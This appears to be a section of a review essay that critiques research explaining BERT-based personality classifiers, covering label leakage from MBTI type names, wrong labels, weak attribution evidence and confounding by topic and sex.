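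## What heatmaps have shown about personality classifiers

Research on explaining personality classifiers began with simple models based on word counts. Long before BERT, psychologists used a program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) to count words in categories such as anger or family. Researchers trained classifiers on counts like these, then asked which categories mattered most.

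### Measured features

In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down* (2020), Mehta, Fatehi and colleagues measured 123 features of the student essays, including LIWC categories and scores from emotion dictionaries and readability formulas. They trained a small neural network on these features and used SHAP to rank the features by influence. The table gives the three most influential features for each trait, with their correlations with the trait in brackets.

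| Trait | Accuracy (always guessing the larger class) | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 60.4% (51.5%) | "Dic" (−0.173), "I" and similar words (−0.136), words about thinking (0.033) |
| Conscientiousness | 57.3% (50.8%) | References to self (0.05), words about causes (0.003), share of unique words (−0.037) |
| Extraversion | 56.9% (51.7%) | How easily the words evoke an image (−0.011), number of sentences (−0.052), age at which people learn the words (0.011) |
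| Agreeableness | 57.0% (53.1%) | Pronouns (0.023), swear words (−0.117), syllables per word (−0.016) |
| Neuroticism | 59.8% (50.0%) | Apostrophes (0.045), anger (0.077), syllables per word (0.035) |

Most of these features have almost no correlation with the trait. Mehta and colleagues suggest that they may matter in combination or have a nonlinear relationship with the trait. But the network may also have learned very little worth explaining, since its accuracy is 57%, compared with 52% for a no-skill baseline.

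The label of the top feature for openness, "Dic", is easy to misread. Mehta and colleagues describe it as the number of unique words, so its negative correlation with openness would mean that open students use a smaller vocabulary. In LIWC, however, "Dic" normally means the share of words that appear in the program's dictionary. By that definition, open students would use more unusual words, which makes better sense.

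The result for swearing is easier to believe, since earlier research also found that agreeable people swear less. Overall, Mehta and colleagues say only that their results "partially align" with earlier findings in psychology.

Measured features can capture habits that a heatmap can't show by colouring any single token, such as a preference for short words. But they don't reflect a word's context, and in this study they predicted personality slightly less well than BERT's embeddings. *Pushing on Personality Detection from Verbal Behavior* (2022) combined the two by joining BERT to a second network that tracks how such features vary through a text.

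### The words behind BERT's predictions

Saeteros and colleagues set out to explain BERT's predictions. They expected moderate accuracy on the essays and misleadingly high accuracy on the Kaggle posts, where they expected many of the influential words to be personality type names.

The researchers held back a tenth of the data for testing and trained one classifier per trait, using RoBERTa for agreeableness because BERT did poorly on it. The word lists come from integrated gradients and cover only correct predictions and words that appeared at least ten times.

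They also compared how often each word occurs in texts from the two classes, with a correction that stops rare words from dominating. This comparison, which doesn't involve a classifier, gives each word a z-score. By the usual convention, a score above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows words that they report from each analysis.

| Trait | Test accuracy | Influential words in the classifier | Words more common among high scorers |
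|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.637 | college, class, music, life, time, love, people | guitar, world, cat, music, words |
| Conscientiousness | 0.602 | work, homework, assignment, classes, people, love, money, time | hope, tonight, able, week |
| Extraversion | 0.620 | sorority, college, awesome, like, definitely, football, weekend, tonight | sorority, im, fun, boyfriend, love |
| Agreeableness | 0.590 | right, class, think, like, well, hate | family, really, weekend, home, Emily |
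| Neuroticism | 0.620 | hate, hurt, wrong, love, people | feel, want, scared, stressed, boyfriend |

Some of the influential words fit their traits well, such as "homework" for conscientiousness and "sorority" for extraversion. But only "music" and "sorority" appear in both columns for the same trait, and the results for "class" seem contradictory. The word is among the five most influential for openness, which Saeteros and colleagues connect with intellectual curiosity, yet students low in openness use it more (z = −2).

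This could be because they ranked positive and negative scores separately. A very common word can then come near the top of the positive list even if its negative scores are just as large, and "class" is bound to be common in essays by students.

The essays also appear to contain few words that reliably separate the classes. Of the 50 words the study lists for the five traits, only five have z-scores above 1.96 or below −1.96: "home", "go", "going", "school" and "class", all signs of low openness. "Sorority" reaches only 1.8 and "family" 1.5. In the forum posts, by contrast, "ENFP" has a z-score of −13.8 as a sign of extraversion.

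It is easy to confuse the analysis of which words influence the classifier with the analysis of which words students use. Dolan (2025), in *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds*, gives "family" and "home" as examples of influential words for agreeableness, but the study lists both as words that agreeable students use more, a finding that doesn't depend on a classifier.

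Keeping only correct predictions doesn't remove lucky guesses either. Suppose a classifier can identify the right label from the text in 24% of cases and picks one of two labels at random in the rest. It will be right 62% of the time, but 38 of those 62 percentage points will be luck. Real classifiers don't divide texts so neatly, but many of the heatmaps behind the word lists may well explain lucky guesses.

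### "Hate" as a sign of agreeableness

The most surprising word in the table is "hate", which counted towards agreeableness. When Saeteros and colleagues read the texts, they found it in sentences such as "I hate it when my parents have to put up money for me", where the student is expressing consideration for others. They conclude that the classifier can distinguish this use of the word from a hostile one. They told Dolan that modern AI "understands context in remarkably nuanced ways".

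This may be true, but the evidence for it is thin. "Hate" also appears in Saeteros and colleagues' examples of low agreeableness, as when a student complains about a man who bumped into them without apologising. Integrated gradients gives "hate" a score in each sentence but doesn't show which other words affected that score, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. They also chose texts with high overall scores for agreeableness, so they were likely to find "hate" alongside kind words. The agreeableness classifier was also the least accurate of the five, at 59%.

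Four edited sentences would test the claim directly:

| | Considerate context | Hostile context |
|---|---|---|
| With "hate" | I hate it when my parents pay for me | I hate it when people bump into me |
| Without "hate" | I don't mind it when my parents pay for me | I don't mind it when people bump into me |

If the classifier uses the context as Saeteros and colleagues believe, "hate" should raise the logit for agreeableness in the first column and lower it in the second. If it raises the logit in both, the classifier has only learned that the word goes with agreeableness in these essays. A proper test would need many such sets of sentences, but each set takes only four runs.

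### Hiding the type names

The study's strongest evidence comes from the Kaggle posts. In the original posts, the words that best separated the classes were nearly all type names, and the texts with the highest attribution scores often mentioned types too. Saeteros and colleagues therefore made a second version of the data, replacing type names and similar terms with BERT's unknown token. This affected 1.6% of the words, or about four in a 256-word fragment. They masked the same share of words at random in a third version. They trained new classifiers on each version.

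| Pair | AUC, original | AUC, type names masked | AUC, random words masked | Share of the advantage over guessing lost with the type names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I/E | 0.739 | 0.596 | 0.729 | 60% |
| N/S | 0.735 | 0.565 | 0.751 | 72% |
| F/T | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.814 | 23% |
| J/P | 0.743 | 0.600 | 0.731 | 59% |

The last column treats an AUC of 0.5 as guessing. For three of the four pairs, more than half of what the classifiers seemed to have learned about personality disappeared when the type names were masked. Random masking changed the AUC by at most 0.016, so the gaps left by masking do not explain the drops. That figure also roughly indicates how much the results vary between training runs, and even the smallest drop from masking type names is more than four times as large.

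Masking the type names hurt the classifiers more than their accuracy suggests. They were still 76.4% accurate on I/E and 86.2% on N/S, but always answering "I" or "N" would score about the same. If these AUCs come from yes-or-no answers, as the Essays results suggest, the share of extraverts the classifiers correctly identified fell from roughly 56% to 28%, and the share of sensing types from roughly 52% to 15%. The shares for introverts and intuitive types hardly fell.

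Masking the type names also removes the apparent advantage of the MBTI over the Big Five. The average AUC is then 0.63 over the four MBTI pairs, compared with 0.61 over the five traits in the essays.

The masked classifiers were newly trained, so this is a remove-and-retrain test, which strictly speaking measures the information in the data. It shows that type names contain information about the declared type that BERT couldn't recover from the other words. It is also good evidence that the original classifiers used the names, since those classifiers did much better and the names were the only extra information they had.

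The experiment doesn't show how well the original classifiers would do on posts without type names. They might do worse than the retrained ones, because a classifier that can rely on "INTJ" during training can predict types without learning subtler cues. Running the original classifiers on the masked test posts would show whether they do, without any more training. The result would matter to anyone planning to use such a classifier outside a personality forum.

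The masked posts also still leak information about type, because the mask symbol itself became a cue. It was the strongest sign of extraversion in the I/E word comparison (z = −9.31), apparently because extraverts on the forum mention types more often. One of the high-scoring masked texts for extraversion consists largely of mask symbols and seems to come from a party game about types. A classifier can predict extraversion from such a text even though the symbols hide which types were mentioned.

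Masking also left some personality jargon in the text. "Ni" (introverted intuition) was the strongest sign of judging, and "ti" (introverted thinking) was the strongest sign of thinking. Terms such as "7w6", from the Enneagram, a rival personality scheme, were signs of extraversion. The AUCs on masked text therefore probably still overstate how well the classifiers could infer a person's type from ordinary language.

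Saeteros and colleagues chose the terms to mask by trial and error, checking how masking them affected performance. If they checked on the test data, they may have favoured terms that happened to matter there, which could make the drops look too large. This is unlikely to explain drops of this size, since the list consists mostly of type names that anyone would have included.

Researchers knew about the leak before anyone made these heatmaps. *Psycholinguistic Tripartite Graph Network for Personality Detection* (2021) deletes words that match a type label, and cites work from 2017 and 2020 for the practice. *From Classification to Ranking* (2026) does the same. Deleting the words leaves no mask symbol for a classifier to learn from, but a rule that matches only type labels will miss "ni" and "7w6".

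Collecting text from outside personality forums doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Is Personality Prediction Possible Based on Reddit Comments?* (2024) used comments from all over Reddit, but found the commenters through MBTI forums. About 630,000 of the comments came from those forums, so the study also had to mask mentions of the types.

### Counting leaks and wrong labels

The audit by Li and colleagues, who had annotators judge writers' types from cleaned text, produced a dataset called MBTIBench. It includes samples from Kaggle, from a Twitter dataset of 1,500 users, and from PANDORA, a collection of posts by 9,067 Reddit users. The study reports these rates:

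| | Kaggle | PANDORA | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users sampled | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Label leakage | 31.21% | 16.56% | 0.62% |
| Useless text, such as links and garbled characters | 15.92% | 2.65% | 43.13% |
| Wrong labels | 29.17% | 29.79% | 29.17% |

The percentages can't be shares of the sampled users, because one Twitter user out of 96 would already be 1.04%. The 31% in the second row therefore doesn't mean that 31% of Kaggle users give away their type. Li and colleagues don't say what they counted. They removed leaks sentence by sentence, so they may have counted sentences, posts or words.

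Leaks in 31% of posts would fit the masking experiment fairly well. Saeteros and colleagues masked 1.6% of all words, and the average Kaggle post has about 25 words, so they masked about four words in every ten posts. If 31% of posts contain a leak, a user with 50 posts would have about 15 that do, and almost every user would have at least one. The rate for the full dataset could differ, because Li and colleagues sampled six users of each type wherever they could, and the full dataset has far more INFPs than ESTJs.

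The wrong labels do correspond to whole numbers of users: 28 of 96, 28 of 94 and 28 of 96. But they would fit equally well if 112 of the individual letters were wrong in each sample, since every user has four letters. The difference is large. If 28 users have at least one wrong letter, most of the declared types are completely right. If 29% of the letters are wrong and the errors are independent, about 75% of users have at least one wrong letter. Users are the more natural reading, because the letter counts would otherwise all have to be multiples of four by coincidence. (The abstract gives an overall rate of 29.58%, while 84 of 286 users would be 29.37%.)

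Whether a label counts as "wrong" depends on how the annotators read the posts. The three annotators had degrees in English and trained with guidelines that psychology students helped to write. According to these guidelines, exclamation marks and "we" suggest extraversion, hedging and "I" suggest introversion, and grammatical errors suggest perceiving. An introvert who uses many exclamation marks could easily end up with a "wrong" label. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another, scoring between 0.46 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

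Perhaps personality type doesn't show much in writing. *Top-Down Influence?* (2022), a study of chief executives' speech, cites research by Štajner and Yenikent that found the MBTI hard to predict from text. They suspect this is because the MBTI, unlike the Big Five, came from theory and not from data.

Replacing the declared labels with the annotators' labels would create a new problem for heatmaps, because a classifier trained on the annotators' labels could learn their guidelines. Its heatmaps would then highlight exclamation marks for extraversion, and they would fit the theory well because the theory had determined the labels.

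### Does a sensible word list validate a classifier?

Saeteros and colleagues treat the match between the influential words and Big Five theory as evidence that their classifiers detect personality. They told Dolan they were "essentially validating" whether high accuracy reflects real understanding. The argument has some force, because if the most influential words for extraversion had been unrelated to it, there would be reason to doubt that the classifier was detecting the trait.

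The researchers themselves judged whether the words and texts fitted the traits, comparing the texts with items from personality questionnaires. They describe no blinding, so they presumably knew which trait each text was supposed to illustrate. They found clear examples of conscientiousness only in isolated cases, so they at least didn't accept everything. They admit that this part of the study was subjective, and propose having a program infer which trait best explains a list of words.

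A convincing list is weaker evidence that a classifier is valid if invalid classifiers often produce one too. Suppose valid classifiers produce a convincing list 90% of the time and invalid ones 70% of the time, because the traits are so broad. Someone who was 50% sure that a classifier was valid should be 56% sure after seeing its list. If a stricter, blind test still passed 90% of valid classifiers but only 20% of invalid ones, a pass would raise that person's confidence from 50% to 82%.

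Researchers could measure, rather than guess, how often invalid classifiers produce word lists that seem to fit the traits. They could shuffle the trait labels among the essays, train the same kind of classifier, and make word lists in the same way. Judges who didn't know which lists came from shuffled labels would then rate how well each list fitted its supposed trait. If the lists from shuffled labels often seemed to fit, the original lists would be weak evidence that the original classifier was valid.

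A classifier could also be valid without producing a sensible list. The way people use pronouns or apostrophes might reflect their personality in ways no theory predicted, and discovering such links is one reason to study language. Requiring the listed words to fit the theory would rule out these discoveries.

Saeteros and colleagues also report no deletion test or other check that the highlighted words affected the Big Five predictions. They do not state the baseline input for integrated gradients, which can strongly affect the scores. For the forum posts, the masking experiment is similar to a deletion test, since the type names ranked highly and removing them made the predictions much worse. The evidence that the classifiers rely on type names is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they recognise the Big Five in ordinary writing.

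A researcher could easily run a comparable test by masking the 20 most influential words for extraversion in the test essays, then masking 20 random, equally common words instead, and comparing the AUCs. If both changes had the same effect, the word list would be little help in understanding how the classifier works, even if the words looked sensible.

### Student life, topic and sex

Even if a classifier does rely on a sensible word, the word may be a sign of something other than the trait. For example, outgoing students may be more likely to join a sorority, so the word "sorority" could be useful evidence of extraversion at an American university. But sororities are for women and hardly exist outside North America, so a classifier that depends on the word would be of little use on essays by German apprentices. Saeteros and colleagues acknowledge that words about college life appear in the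 lists for several traits.

Topic causes a similar problem on the forum. After masking, the words associated with thinking included "logic", "argument" and "research". These may reflect the logical decision-making that the theory describes, or an interest in science. A warm-hearted physicist who posts about research would be a good test case. The explanations that Harbison and Goel collected show the same problem in prompted models.

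Sex may be the most serious confounder, because it is easier to detect than personality. *The Written Self* applied BERT and integrated gradients to stream-of-consciousness essays by 2,240 undergraduates, and identified the writer's sex with 82.8% accuracy. In the study by Saeteros and colleagues, accuracy was below 64% for every trait. Of the five traits, neuroticism was the strongest predictor of language typical of each sex, with an odds ratio of 2.11, followed by extraversion and agreeableness.

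By a rough calculation, sex alone could account for half of the classifier's advantage over guessing when it predicts neuroticism. In two groups of equal size, an odds ratio of 2.11 could mean that 59% of women and 41% of men are above the median for neuroticism. A classifier that detected only sex, with 82.8% accuracy, and labelled every apparent woman neurotic and every apparent man calm would be right about neuroticism 56% of the time. The real classifier was right 62% of the time. Its heatmaps might highlight "boyfriend", which is more common in essays by neurotic students, and a reader could easily take this as a sign of emotional dependence.

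*The Written Self* also found that sex differences in language often shrink at extreme levels of a trait. For example, very neurotic men and women may write more like each other than average men and women do. If so, the confusion between sex and personality would be worst for people near the middle of the scale, who make up most of any sample.

The same problem could affect F/T, the MBTI pair that survived masking best. Women choose feeling over thinking much more often than men do, so a classifier could do fairly well on this pair by recognising the writer's sex. In *Who Are You Behind the Screen?*, a study of Telegram messages, Shahnazari and Ayyoubzadeh (2025) note that signs of MBTI type and gender overlap and need careful separation. Gjurković relates features of Reddit users' writing to their age and gender as well as their traits, which can show when an apparent sign of personality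 might have another explanation.

A text can still reveal its writer's or subject's sex after the obvious words are removed. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) trained three language models on letters without explicit references to gender, then used SHAP to find the subtler words that still revealed the applicant's gender. To reduce noise, it considered only words that appeared at least 20 times. The same procedure would suit personality essays. Words that rank highly for both sex and neuroticism would be suspect, because a personality classifier might be using them as cues to the writer's sex.

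A more direct check is to calculate the AUC for neuroticism separately among women and among men. A classifier that had learned only to recognise sex would score about 0.5 in each group, because sex doesn't vary within a group. If the AUC stayed near its original value in both groups, sex couldn't be the main explanation. This check requires knowing each writer's sex, but no new training. A researcher could also calculate the AUC separately for students who mention sororities and those who don't.
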